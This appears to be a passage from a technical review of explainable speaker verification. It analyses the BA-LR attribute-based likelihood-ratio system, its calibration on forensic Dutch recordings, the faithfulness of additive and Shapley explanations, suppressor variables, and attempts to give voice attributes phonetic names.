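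| Test set | Speakers | Trials | EER, x-vectors | EER, attributes | Minimum cost, attributes | Actual cost, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1 | 1,251 | 112,558 | 1.37% | 3.7% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| SITW | 180 | 7,316 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| VOiCES | 100 | 72,886 | 3.96% | 4.7% | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Using the attributes nearly tripled the error rate on VoxCeleb1 but raised it by less than a fifth on VOiCES. Ben-Amor and colleagues consider the average loss of 1.72 percentage points moderate for an explainable system.

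The thesis reports slightly different results for a version of the scoring adapted to speech, with error rates of 3.5%, 4% and 5.12% and actual costs of 0.48, 0.49 and 0.89. On VOiCES, the system classified about 95% of trials correctly at the balanced threshold, but its ratios were hardly better than no information. Ben-Amor describes them as poorly calibrated.

One comparison in the thesis separates the effect of the attributes from that of the formula. Ben-Amor also scored the 205-bit strings with cosine similarity, which measures how much two lists overlap and ignores typicality and drop-out. The error rate on VoxCeleb1 was 3.42%, marginally better than the 3.5% with likelihood ratios, so most of the loss compared with x-vectors occurs before the formula is applied. The formula describes each contribution in terms of typicality and error, but it doesn't improve recognition on that test.

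### The test on Dutch forensic recordings

The Netherlands Forensic Institute's NFI-FRIDA database resembles real casework more closely than celebrity speech does. It contains telephone conversations by 302 Dutch-speaking men, recorded on two days at least a week apart, indoors and outdoors, in quiet and in noise. Ben-Amor and colleagues used recordings from three of the devices: a good headset microphone, a distant microphone that imitates a poor police interview recording, and a police system for intercepting calls. They kept the network and all attribute parameters learned from VoxCeleb2 unchanged.

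They compared three ways of arriving at a final score. The plain sum adds the 205 log-ratios. Global calibration multiplies that sum by one number and adds another, which preserves the order of the trials as long as the multiplier is positive. Fusion gives each attribute its own weight:

$$\text{score}=w_0+\sum_j w_j\,\ln LR_j$$

An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets some weights to exactly zero. After fusion, an attribute contributes its weighted term instead of its own log-ratio. The team used logistic regression to fit the parameters of both methods on 150 speakers, then tested them on other speakers. They repeated this with fifteen random splits and published the best one for each condition. The ranges below cover the different locations and noise levels.

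| | Headset | Police interview | Intercepted telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER, plain sum | 0.43–1.22% | 2.07–4.27% | 10.05–12.61% |
| EER, fusion | 0.5–1.87% | 2.37–2.82% | 7.18–7.84% |
| EER, x-vectors | 0.28–1.02% | 1.43–1.59% | 8.16–11.1% |
| Actual cost, plain sum | 0.59–0.64 | 1.71–8.26 | 8.78–10.2 |
| Actual cost, global calibration | 0.03–0.08 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Actual cost, fusion | 0.02–0.10 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.27–0.30 |
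| Attributes kept by fusion | 132–159 | 119–144 | 101–128 |

The plain sum separated Dutch speakers well on the headset, even though the system was trained mostly on English. However, its likelihood ratios were poorly calibrated. A cost of 10 means that the two averages in the formula add up to 20. If nearly all of that came from one kind of trial, the typical ratio for those trials would favor the wrong answer by about a million to one. In the noisy police recordings, the cost was 8.26 with an error rate of only 4.27%.

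Under the equation, this could happen if a telephone line made the network detect fewer attributes, because some mismatches between different speakers would become shared absences. For each attribute in the table of contributions, that change raises the score by more than a point, and across 205 attributes the excess could be very large. Counting the attributes detected on each device would show whether this was the cause. Ben-Amor and colleagues list more general causes: the change of language, the recording conditions, parameters estimated on a different population, and attributes that are not fully independent.

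Global calibration removed most of the excess cost by fitting only a shift and a scale, so much of the error was in the overall level and scale of the scores. The shift also absorbs the constant −ln *T* terms, but neither parameter can correct one attribute's strength relative to another's.

Fusion reduced the error rate on the telephone recordings by between a quarter and two fifths. It also outperformed the x-vectors there, although Ben-Amor and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fair, because fusion was trained on Dutch telephone speech and the x-vectors were not. On the headset recordings, fusion raised the error rate in all four conditions. The team suspects overfitting, which is plausible because 205 weights were fitted to about 870 same-speaker pairs.

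In one split of the telephone data, the error rate fell and then rose as the team gradually weakened the penalty so that fusion kept more attributes. The last attributes added therefore did more harm than good with the weights they received, even though an attribute with correct ratios is harmless on average.

Publishing only the best of fifteen splits makes all these figures somewhat optimistic. The telephone test sets were also small, with about 53 speakers. Both limitations cast doubt on small differences, such as the one between 0.10 and 0.12, but not on the gap between costs of 10 and 0.4.

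### Attributes made to order

Ben-Amor's thesis introduces a second way of producing attributes, a *binary auto-encoder*. This is a network that encodes a 256-number x-vector as 512 bits and then tries to reconstruct the x-vector from those bits. It converts negative values to 0 and positive values to 1 during training, so it learns to work with binary values. Rounding normally blocks training, because a tiny change in a value usually leaves the bit unchanged. To avoid this, Ben-Amor uses the standard method of ignoring the rounding step when calculating how to adjust the network.

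A second training goal limits how many speakers have each attribute. If the number exceeds a target, the network is penalized by the square of the excess. An attribute's typicality, or how common it is among speakers, therefore depends partly on the target the developer chose and not only on how human voices vary.

On VoxCeleb1, the new attributes gave an error rate of 2.46% with the likelihood-ratio formula, compared with 3.5% for the older 205 attributes. Cosine similarity again did slightly better, at 2.22%. The x-vectors rebuilt from the 512 bits gave 1.8%, so the bits preserved more information about the speaker than the likelihood-ratio formula or cosine similarity used.

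Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, now maintains a software library, also called *BA-LR*, that builds on the thesis. According to Inria's *Binary-Attribute representation extraction*, the library's encoder likewise turns 256 numbers into 512 attributes. Inria's *Scorers* lists several ways to turn these attributes into a score. One of them, for speech, has a default drop-in of 0.12 and leaves an attribute unscored if its typicality is below 0.0001. A formula that divides by *T* needs some such limit because an attribute found in only one profile has a typicality of zero.

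The library's default method avoids that division. In Inria's *Beta-Bernouilli Scoring*, each speaker has their own probability *p* of showing the attribute in a recording. Nobody observes *p* directly, but its spread across the population follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The method estimates both from how often each reference speaker showed the attribute. It doesn't use profiles, so one false detection among 170 recordings no longer marks a speaker as having the attribute.

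Suppose the known speaker's recordings show the attribute $a_e$ times and lack it $n_e$ times, and the questioned recordings show it $a_t$ times and lack it $n_t$ times. Write *m*(*a*, *n*) for the probability of one particular series of *a* recordings with the attribute and *n* without it, averaged over the possible values of *p*. With *B* as the beta function, this is

$$m(a,n)=\frac{B(\alpha+a,\;\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

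The likelihood ratio divides the probability that a single *p* produced all the recordings by the probability that two separate values produced the two sets:

$$LR=\frac{m(a_e+a_t,\;n_e+n_t)}{m(a_e,n_e)\;m(a_t,n_t)}$$

For one recording on each side, this simplifies to

$$LR_{11}=\frac{(\alpha+1)(\alpha+\beta)}{\alpha(\alpha+\beta+1)},\qquad LR_{00}=\frac{(\beta+1)(\alpha+\beta)}{\beta(\alpha+\beta+1)},\qquad LR_{10}=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

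With α = 1 and β = 4, speakers show the attribute in 20% of recordings on average. Shared presence has a ratio of 1.67, shared absence 1.04 and a mismatch 0.83. These cases occur in 4%, 64% and 32% of different-speaker trials, so the average ratio over those trials is 0.067 + 0.667 + 0.267 = 1. The formula $1+c/q^2$ from the two-state model still holds, with *c* as the variance of *p* across speakers, but *p* can now take any value between 0 and 1 instead of just two values.

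Extra recordings of the known speaker strengthen the evidence. If three recordings all show the attribute, finding it in the questioned recording has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, compared with 1.67 when there is only one recording. If none of the three shows it, the ratio is 0.63, compared with 0.83 for one recording.

Within the model, the average is 1 for any α and β. Real trials can still fail the check if a beta distribution fits the speakers poorly, or if a telephone line changes how often the network detects the attribute. Multiplying the ratios of 512 attributes also assumes that the attributes are independent.

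Typicality has also been used outside the likelihood ratio. In *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for judging whether individual dimensions of a speaker representation are interpretable. They trained many models with three kinds of sparse auto-encoder and compared several measures of interpretability, using typicality as a guide tied to the speaker task. They recommend MI-DCI, a supervised measure of disentanglement (broadly, how cleanly a representation assigns separate speaker characteristics to separate dimensions), partly because it agrees with typicality. This agreement makes typicality convenient for choosing a model, but typicality does not measure discriminative power.

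## What an exact sum guarantees and what it leaves open

The 2024 BA-LR equation misstates the strength of many pieces of evidence, yet a list of its terms is an exact account of how the system reached its score. The exactness comes from the form of the score, a constant plus one term per attribute:

$$S(x)=b+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is what the system observed about attribute *j*, for example that both recordings show it, and $f_j$ turns that observation into a number. Deleting the term for attribute *k* changes the score by exactly $f_k(x_k)$, whatever the system observed about the other attributes. This holds whether the term is 0.04 or 2.30.

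Many explanation methods rely on the *Shapley value*, a feature's average marginal effect on the output over all orders in which features can be added. If the output is a sum and adding a feature means adding its term, the marginal effect is the same in every order, so the Shapley value equals the term. In Ben-Amor's courtroom sketch, breathiness adds 1.61 whether it is added before or after nasality. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review, calls additive models interpretable because they combine functions of one feature each. For a voice attribute, such a function has three possible values, one each for shared presence, shared absence and a mismatch.

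Explanations of other models often guarantee only *completeness*, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define as contributions that add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Completeness alone does little to ensure that small contributions are accurate. A method could overstate twenty weak contributions by 0.05 each and understate twenty others by the same amount, and the total would still be right. In an additive score, deleting each term in turn and recomputing would expose these errors.

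### Where zero lies

Suppose a developer adds 1 to every value of one attribute's term and subtracts 1 from every value of another's. This changes every explanation without changing any trial's score. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) describes the general problem that a function can have many decompositions into components, so an extra rule must select one. When each term depends on one attribute and the attributes can vary separately, the terms can differ between decompositions only by constants that cancel in the sum. If $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$ equals $g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$ for every combination of values, then $f_1-g_1$ equals $g_2-f_2$. The first difference depends only on $x_1$ and the second only on $x_2$, so both must be constant.

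Choosing these constants means choosing a *reference*, the input or population against which a contribution is measured. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution needs one, even if it is not stated. Common choices are an input of all zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

A log-likelihood ratio has a natural zero, where the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses. Explanations of linear models often measure contributions relative to the average input instead. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) gives the contribution of feature *i* as $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, its weight times its difference from its mean. For attribute A, which is rare and well detected, this means subtracting its average term.

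| Observation of A | Measured from LR = 1 | From the average different-speaker trial | From the average same-speaker trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | +2.52 | +2.56 | +2.46 |
| Both absent | +0.024 | +0.062 | −0.030 |
| Mismatch | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.81 |

Shared absence is slight evidence for the same speaker, as the first column shows. Its value in the last column is negative because the same-speaker average includes the occasional match worth 2.52, so a trial without one falls slightly below that average. Both entries are exact, but a juror who saw −0.030 would probably conclude, wrongly, that the absence of A counted against a shared speaker. Shared presence would not cause this confusion, because its value stays near 2.5 in every column.

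A small term does not always change sign in this way. The terms of attribute C, the poorly detected one, average within 0.001 of zero in both kinds of trial, so subtracting either average hardly alters them. The sign is more likely to change when the reference is a single trial. Shared absence of C contributes 0.0325 on its own, which favours the same speaker, but it contributes 0.0325 − 0.0482 = −0.016 when compared with a trial in which both recordings show C.

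The difference between two observations of one attribute does not depend on the reference. In all three columns, a mismatch on A scores 0.78 less than shared absence. It is therefore safer to write "The score is 0.78 higher than if only one recording had shown A" than "A contributed +0.024".

Changing the reference can also hide a fault. An explanation measured from the average trial would move BA-LR's −ln *T* (1.86 points for attribute 9) from the attribute's entry into the constant *b*. The entry would look more sensible, but the score would be just as inflated.

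### Counting the same evidence more than once

If 150 weak attributes each add 0.04 to the score in a trial, the sum is 6, a likelihood ratio of about 400. If the attributes are really 30 properties, each detected by five attributes that always agree, the sum should be only 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, a ratio of about 3.3. Deleting any one of the 150 terms still lowers the score by exactly 0.04, so the explanation is faithful to the model even though the model's likelihood ratio is more than 100 times too large.

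Even weak correlation between terms can make the sum overstate the evidence as much as five identical copies would. If *n* terms have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the variance of their sum is $1+(n-1)r$ times what it would be if they were independent. For 205 terms and a correlation of 0.02, this factor is 5.1. If the scores are normally distributed, with the same spread in both kinds of trial, the correct log-likelihood ratio is then about a fifth of the sum.

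This makes the low correlations between attributes less reassuring than Ben-Amor and colleagues took them to be. Those correlations were between the network's values for single recordings, before rounding to bits, not between terms in a trial. Positive and negative correlations may also cancel. Still, a chart in which every pair looks nearly independent does not rule out a large error in a sum of 205 terms.

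The chain rule avoids double counting, but its shares depend on the order of the attributes. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also allow features to form groups, with one weight for each group. Grouping the five copies of each property would give 30 entries of 0.04 and a correct total, and nobody would have to decide which copy came first, but it is difficult to know which attributes belong together.

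Correlated attributes also make it unclear what it means to remove one. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of doing so. An *interventional* Shapley value replaces the missing feature with values drawn independently of the remaining features, whereas an *observational* one uses the remaining features to predict it. For the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, with every feature equal to 1 and a mean of 0, the interventional contributions are 1, 2 and 3. If the last two features have a correlation of 0.8, the observational contributions are 1, 2.4 and 2.6, because each of the two gets some credit for helping to predict the other.

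The observational method can even credit a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input and had an interventional contribution of zero, but its observational contribution was not zero because it correlates with the inputs. They call the interventional values "true to the model" and the observational ones "true to the data", and recommend choosing between them by purpose. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) reports that researchers remain divided between the two approaches. The interventional value is the relevant one for faithfulness, since body mass index had no part in the calculation.

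### Contributions after calibration and fusion

Global calibration rescales every term by the same factor. If all 150 attributes in the earlier example were each counted five times, a factor of 0.2 would correct the score and shrink each entry from 0.04 to 0.008. An explanation that still showed 0.04 would describe the uncalibrated score, which the system no longer reports.

Multiplying every contribution by the same factor can correct the total, but it cannot correct each attribute's share when some attributes are double counted more than others. If a strong attribute worth 2.30, counted once, is added to the 150 weak ones, the plain sum is 8.30 and the true evidence is 3.50. A factor of 0.42 gives the correct total, but it shows the strong attribute as 0.97 and the weak ones together as 2.53. The weak attributes then make up most of the calibrated explanation, although about two thirds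 of the evidence came from the strong one.

The shift that global calibration adds belongs to no attribute, so it is best listed as a separate entry. Spreading a shift of −10 equally over 205 attributes would make the list add up without that entry, but it would subtract 0.049 from each contribution. A contribution of +0.04 would become −0.009, while strong contributions would barely change.

Fusion changes contributions more because it weights each attribute separately. In the Dutch experiment, an explanation based on the original ratios would credit at least 46 attributes that had no effect on the fused score. Ben-Amor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each of ten combinations of device and setting, so the same match could raise the score on one device and have no effect on another.

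The penalty that produces the zero weights particularly affects weak attributes. Ben-Amor and colleagues standardised the log-ratios before fitting, which normally means subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An attribute's ideal weight is then proportional to how much its term varies. This weight is about 0.34 for attribute B, the fairly well-detected one held by half of all speakers, and 0.04 for C. The improvement in fit from including an attribute grows roughly with the square of its weight, but the penalty grows only in proportion to the weight, so for a small enough weight the penalty exceeds the improvement. If the penalty takes 0.05 off every weight, B's weight falls to 0.29 and C drops out, even though C's evidence is real.

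Subtracting the mean also changes the reference point. About 97% of the pairs in a typical headset training set came from different speakers, so a standardised term of zero is close to the average different-speaker trial. For attribute A, the term for shared absence would then be about +0.059 before weighting instead of +0.024. Converting the weights back to the original units restores the old zero and moves the difference into the constant, without changing any score.

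Ben-Amor and colleagues believe that fusion gave some attributes zero weight because the change of recording conditions had damaged them, but an attribute can also get zero weight because it is weak or because another one duplicates it. If five attributes are identical, this kind of penalty is the same whether each gets a weight of 0.2 or one gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. The score is also the same, but the explanation has five entries of 0.008 in the first case and a single entry of 0.04 in the second.

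Chen and colleagues found the same problem in gene-activity data from leukaemia patients, for which they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A model fitted with this penalty tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. When they added a second penalty, on the squares of the weights, credit was spread across the group in the model itself. A weak attribute's contribution can therefore depend on a modelling choice that hardly affects how well the system predicts.

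### From the score to a probability or a decision

The terms add up only on the log-odds scale. Starting from even odds, nasality in the courtroom sketch raises the probability of a shared speaker from 0.50 to 0.91, a gain of 0.41. If breathiness has already raised the probability to 0.83, nasality raises it to 0.98, a gain of only 0.15. Nasality contributes 2.30 to the score in both cases, but its contribution in probability depends on the order in which the attributes are added, unless it is averaged over orders.

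The effect of a weak contribution on the probability depends on the rest of the evidence. An explanation can list an attribute at +0.05 log-odds for two cases in which removing it has very different effects. If the probability is near 50%, removing the attribute lowers it by about 1.25 percentage points. If the probability is 99.75%, which corresponds to log-odds of 6, removing the attribute lowers it by about 0.01 percentage points.

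The effect of removing a term also depends on the prior odds. With a likelihood ratio of 50, removing a term of 0.05 lowers the probability of a shared speaker by 0.0022 if the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and by 0.0010 if they are even. The expert who reports the ratio usually cannot know the prior odds, because they depend on the other evidence in the case.

A decision is cruder still, because it shows only which side of the threshold the score is on. Suppose several attributes each contribute +0.05. If the score is 0.10 above the threshold, deleting one of them leaves the decision unchanged and deleting three reverses it. If the score is only 0.03 above, deleting any one reverses it. A person whom the system has rejected can reasonably ask whether the decision would have been different without a particular attribute, but the answer depends on both the attribute's contribution and the score's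 distance from the threshold.

### Attributes that only correct others

The score may need an attribute that carries no information about the class by itself. Suppose the class is +1 or −1, $x_1$ is the class plus noise, and $x_2$ is that noise alone. The score $x_1-x_2$ equals the class exactly, although a classifier that had only $x_2$ would be guessing. Statisticians call $x_2$ a *suppressor variable* because it suppresses noise in another variable.

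If the signal is −1 and the noise is 3, then $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 3. The contributions are +2 and −3, and the score is −1. Without $x_2$, the score would be +2 and the decision would be wrong. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, $x_1$ alone would misclassify 31% of cases, while the two features together would misclassify none.

Stefan Haufe and others used examples of this kind in 2014 to argue that the weights of linear models are hard to interpret. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extended the analysis to features whose noise is only partly shared. If the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of *c*, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

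$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In one illustration, Wilming and colleagues use a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which give a ratio of −1.01. The uninformative feature then has slightly more weight than the informative one, and other settings can more than double its relative weight.

Wilming and colleagues derived the outputs of a range of explanation methods for this classifier. Most assign nonzero importance to $x_2$, including both common versions of Shapley values. The few that assign it zero use the data as well as the model. One of these, *Pattern*, computes the covariance between each feature and the score. For $x_2$ in the simple example, this is the covariance between noise and signal, which is zero.

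Researchers disagree about whether crediting $x_2$ is an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one with a statistical association with the target, so any credit to $x_2$ is wrong by definition. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes the same view, as its title indicates. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls explanations that highlight such variables misleading, but accepts that the variables are crucial to the model's performance. Before most of this work appeared, Chen and colleagues argued the opposite, that anyone who wants to explain the model itself should credit the features it uses.

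Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning here. They note that the score in the simple example is statistically independent of $x_2$, despite the weight on $x_2$, and that a real change in the noise would not change the score. This is correct, because more noise raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and their effects on the score cancel. But raising only the number entered for $x_2$ by 1 lowers the score by 1. Whether the model uses $x_2$ therefore depends on which change is meant. Faithfulness concerns what the model computed from the numbers it received, so by that standard −3 is the right entry for $x_2$, although a reader would be wrong to take it as evidence about the class.

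An example from medicine shows how easily that happens. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test. In their simplified model, glucose *G* is 85 plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake *C*, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. If 15% of patients have diabetes, Bayes' rule turns this into an exact sum:

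$$\log\text{-odds of diabetes}=0.4\,G-0.16\,C-43.7$$

For a glucose reading of 130, raising the carbohydrate intake at breakfast from 60 to 100 lowers the probability of diabetes from 21% to 0.04%. The contribution of breakfast falls by 6.4, which is correct because the larger meal accounts for the high reading. This drop does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe propose Shapley values that treat the other features as set from outside instead of observed. If someone sets glucose by hand, its value carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a contribution of zero. These values suit a question about the causes of diabetes, but they no longer describe the classifier, which subtracts 0.16 for each unit of carbohydrate. The method also needs a causal diagram of the features, which nobody has for 205 unnamed voice attributes. Testing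 each feature alone would be simpler, but Martin and Haufe reject it as a general solution because some information appears only when features are combined.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) compares how much of the target's variance two features explain together with the sum of what each explains alone. Suppression and double counting can both be seen as differences between these two quantities. For suppression, take a normally distributed signal and noise of equal variance. Then $x_1$ explains half the variance, $x_2$ explains none, and together they explain all of it, which exceeds the sum by half the variance. For double counting, take two exact copies of the signal. Each explains all the variance alone and they explain no more together, which falls short of the sum by the full variance. Neither case involves an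 interaction, so even a purely additive model can contain both effects. A single importance number per feature does not separate them.

Without knowledge of the data, a suppressor's contribution also looks like that of a confounder, a variable that affects both a feature and the target and so creates an association between them. *Feature salience* (2026) illustrates both with watermarks on images. A watermark that is more common in one class is a confounder, and the model uses it as a clue. One that only covers part of the object can be a suppressor, which the model uses to remove the watermark's effect. In hiring, according to Haufe and colleagues, a non-zero weight on an applicant's sex may mean that the model uses sex as information or that it removes the influence of sex from other features, so an auditor who sees only the contribution cannot tell which.

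An additive score never credits a suppressor if the system computes each attribute's likelihood ratio separately and correctly. An attribute that is uninformative alone then has a ratio of 1 in every case and contributes nothing, so the system also loses the accuracy a suppressor could add. Fusion fits all the weights together and can use suppressors whenever their terms vary, as they may in BA-LR because its ratios are not correct. The fusion formula also allows negative weights. An attribute that responds to the telephone line could receive one, so that a match on it lowers the score and offsets line effects in other attributes. Overfitting can produce negative weights too, but the two causes can be distinguished by testing whether the weight still improves the score on speakers who were not in the training set.

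## Whether named attributes match what the system uses

Knowing an attribute's exact contribution to the score explains little if the attribute's name is wrong. BA-LR's attributes began as numbered positions, and researchers have had to look for names afterwards.

### Describing the attributes in phonetic terms

In 2023, Ben-Amor and colleagues described each attribute using 88 acoustic descriptors that software can compute from any recording, including pitch, loudness, formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) and small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds. For each attribute, they gathered recordings in which the network had detected it and an equal number from speakers who had never shown it. They then trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to separate the two groups using the descriptors. They used Shapley values to rank the descriptors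 by their influence on the tree.

The trees were right in 60% to 97% of cases on their training data, depending on the attribute, while guessing would have been right half the time. On a separate collection of speakers, their accuracy was 11 percentage points lower on average. If the tree with 60% accuracy lost that much, it would do no better than guessing.

A second statistical method selected about 80% of the same descriptors. The ranking is therefore less likely to be an accident of one method, but both methods used the same recordings and the same 88 descriptors. If an attribute responded to something outside that list, both would select whichever descriptors happened to vary with it. Ben-Amor and colleagues add that turning a combination of descriptors into a recognisable speech property still takes human expertise.

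The trees' accuracy fell as typicality rose, which shows that common attributes are the hardest to describe. Ben-Amor and colleagues instead conclude that the most discriminative attributes are also the best described, which again treats rarity as discriminative power. Common attributes may be hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated properties of the voice, or to something the descriptors miss. Many of their detections may also be errors, in which case recordings with and without the attribute would sound much alike. Several properties, including sex and everything that varies with it, also divide speakers roughly in half, so a common attribute has more plausible wrong names than a rare one.

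The comparison also left out the most informative recordings, those in which the network did not detect an attribute it had detected in other recordings of the same speaker. A good name for an attribute should explain that difference. The team took its negative examples only from speakers who had never shown the attribute, which for attribute 207 excludes nearly four in five recordings of the speakers who have it. The tree therefore learned to separate two groups of people, and it could have used any property that differs between them.

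In *Identification du locuteur*, a French study from 2024, Millot, Gendrot and Bonastre started from properties that listeners can hear. They labelled 38 speakers as creaky (with irregular vibration of the vocal folds), 31 as breathy and 32 as modal (ordinary), and added 100 randomly chosen speakers as a control group. They compared how often each of the 206 attributes active in their version of the system appeared in each group. They kept the eight that differed most between creaky and breathy voices, and tested whether these varied with acoustic measures.

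Four of the eight attributes varied with measures of phonation, the way the vocal folds vibrate. Another three varied with sex and pitch, although the team had picked them for their link to phonation. Only 16% of the creaky speakers were women, compared with 58% of the breathy ones, so an attribute that responds to sex can easily look like one that responds to breathiness. The eighth, attribute 3, matched none of the measures.

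Some names became more doubtful when the team listened to the recordings. Attribute 85 appeared 4.6 times as often in creaky speakers as in the control group, which suggests the name "creaky voice", but it also appeared 3.1 times as often in modal speakers. In 80% of the recordings that showed it, the team heard a vowel lasting at least half a second, such as the French hesitation "euh". Attribute 51 appeared when a recording contained breath or echo, especially when the speaker was close to the microphone. If a court were told that attribute 51 meant a breathy voice, it could mistake a shared echo for a shared vocal trait.

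### Predicting traits from the attributes

In 2025, Millot and colleagues did the reverse and tried to predict three traits from the attributes. They trained decision trees on 433 three-second extracts from 63 French speakers and tested them on 86 more from 16 other French speakers. They then ranked the attributes by their contribution to each tree and repeated the experiment with only the top five or ten.

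| Trait | Random guessing | Always naming the commonest class | All 206 attributes | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 classes) | 50% | about 66% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Age (3 classes) | 33% | about 43% | 45% | 48% | 60% |
| Phonation type (3 classes) | 33% | about 38% | 49% | 36% | 41% |

The third column is an illustrative calculation from the mix of classes in the whole dataset, which may differ from the mix in the test set. Against that baseline, the result for gender looks convincing, but the accuracy for age looks barely better than always answering "over 60". A fairer measure is the share of each class that the tree identified correctly, averaged over the classes, because always giving the same answer can't score above 33%. The tree scored 49% for age and 53% for phonation, so the attributes probably carry some information about both.

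With only 16 test speakers, the smaller differences mean little. The improvement for gender from 86% to 91% is about four extracts, fewer than the average speaker supplied. The larger gain for age, about thirteen extracts, could come from two or three speakers. Removing attributes helped, which is not surprising because a tree with 206 inputs and 433 examples can easily fit chance patterns in the training data, and all three trees had classified that data perfectly.

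Gender seems to depend on very few attributes, since two were enough for 88%. Results for phonation got worse when Millot and colleagues kept only the top five or ten attributes. They suggest that the attributes encode phonation only indirectly, perhaps split across finer acoustic features. If so, no single entry in an explanation could correctly be labelled "breathiness", although many entries would depend on it a little.

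Differences between the recording collections could also explain the results on age and phonation. Of the 154 extracts from speakers under 30, 123 came from one collection, which contained no older speakers. Of the 150 creaky extracts, 102 came from another collection. An attribute that responded to the microphone or the room could therefore help predict age without responding to age itself. Keeping the test speakers separate from the training speakers doesn't prevent this if both groups include people from the same collections.

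The names from the two French studies also don't match. None of the four attributes that the 2024 study linked to phonation was among the ten most useful for predicting phonation in the 2025 study. Attribute 157, which the earlier study linked to women with low-pitched voices, was in the list for age. Attribute 144, linked to men with low-pitched voices, was in the lists for both gender and phonation. This shows that an attribute's name can depend on the recordings and the method that researchers use to find it. The earlier names may still be right, because a tree that has used one attribute gains nothing from another that carries the same information.

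Millot and colleagues assume that an attribute encodes a trait if it helps predict the trait, and they conclude that the extractor relies partly on these traits. But an attribute can help predict a trait it doesn't encode. A tree can predict gender from an attribute that responds to pitch, because men and women differ in pitch. Every attribute enters the BA-LR sum, so an attribute related to gender does affect the score, but it may be useful for another reason. For example, an attribute that appears only in women with low voices can help tell two women apart, which gender can't. Better evidence that the system uses a trait would come from altering only that trait in a recording and checking whether the attribute and the score change.

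### Systems built on named properties

A developer can avoid searching for names by training the system on named properties from the start. In *Explainable Attribute-Based Speaker Verification*, Wu and colleagues trained separate classifiers for gender, nationality, profession and age, with professions taken from Wikipedia. A second, simpler model then uses how similar two recordings are on these four attributes to predict whether they share a speaker. Because each classifier was trained on labels, there is more reason to think its output matches its name than there is for a BA-LR position.

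Relying on named attributes makes the system less accurate. The best version had an equal error rate of 18%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary speaker-recognition network. Correct attribute labels would have reduced the error only to 15%, so most of the loss comes from the list of attributes, which is too short to identify individual speakers.

Even here, an attribute's name may not fully describe what the system uses. Wu and colleagues compared attributes in two ways. The hard method checks whether the two recordings receive the same label. The soft method compares the classifier's full lists of probabilities, for example 80% female and 20% male. The lowest error was 18% with soft comparison and 23% with hard comparison. With gender alone, soft comparison gave an error of 34%, slightly lower than the 36% obtained from the speakers' true genders.

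The predicted gender probabilities outperformed the true gender labels, so they may contain information about the voice beyond gender. For example, if a classifier gives one woman 99% and another 80%, those probabilities also reflect a difference between their voices. The gap in performance is only two percentage points on a test set of 40 speakers, so this result is only suggestive.

The results for profession support the same conclusion. The best two classifiers predicted the right profession for only about two thirds of recordings, yet a soft comparison of their outputs gave an error of 26%, almost as low as the 25% from correct labels. Consistent mistakes can help to recognise a speaker. If the classifier always labels a certain actor as a politician, two recordings of that actor will still match, though under the wrong profession.

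*ExPO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the accuracy of an ordinary network by using phonemes as the named units. The system marks where each phoneme occurs, averages the network's internal values over each one, and pools the averages into a single representation of the speaker. The final score is the similarity between the representations from two recordings. The explanation shows how similar the recordings are on each phoneme.

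To judge this explanation, Ma and colleagues average the phoneme similarities into an "evidence score", which does not affect the decision. They consider the explanation better the closer this score is to the final score. On one standard test, the evidence score had an equal error rate of 6.78% and the final score 1.55%.

Such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because both numbers depend on whether the speaker is the same. Two unrelated systems with these error rates would make the same decision in about 92% of trials. Agreement also can't show that the phoneme labels are right, because the evidence score is an average. If someone shuffled the labels, so that the similarity for one vowel appeared under another's name, the score would be the same and the explanation would pass just as well.

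ExPO uses the phoneme values to compute its final score, which gives the explanation a better foundation than agreement alone. But the pooling step combines these values with the variation between phonemes, and a further layer then weights the result. A phoneme with a similarity of 0.95 may therefore have had a large effect on the final score or almost none. The evidence score does not reflect this difference because it counts every phoneme equally.

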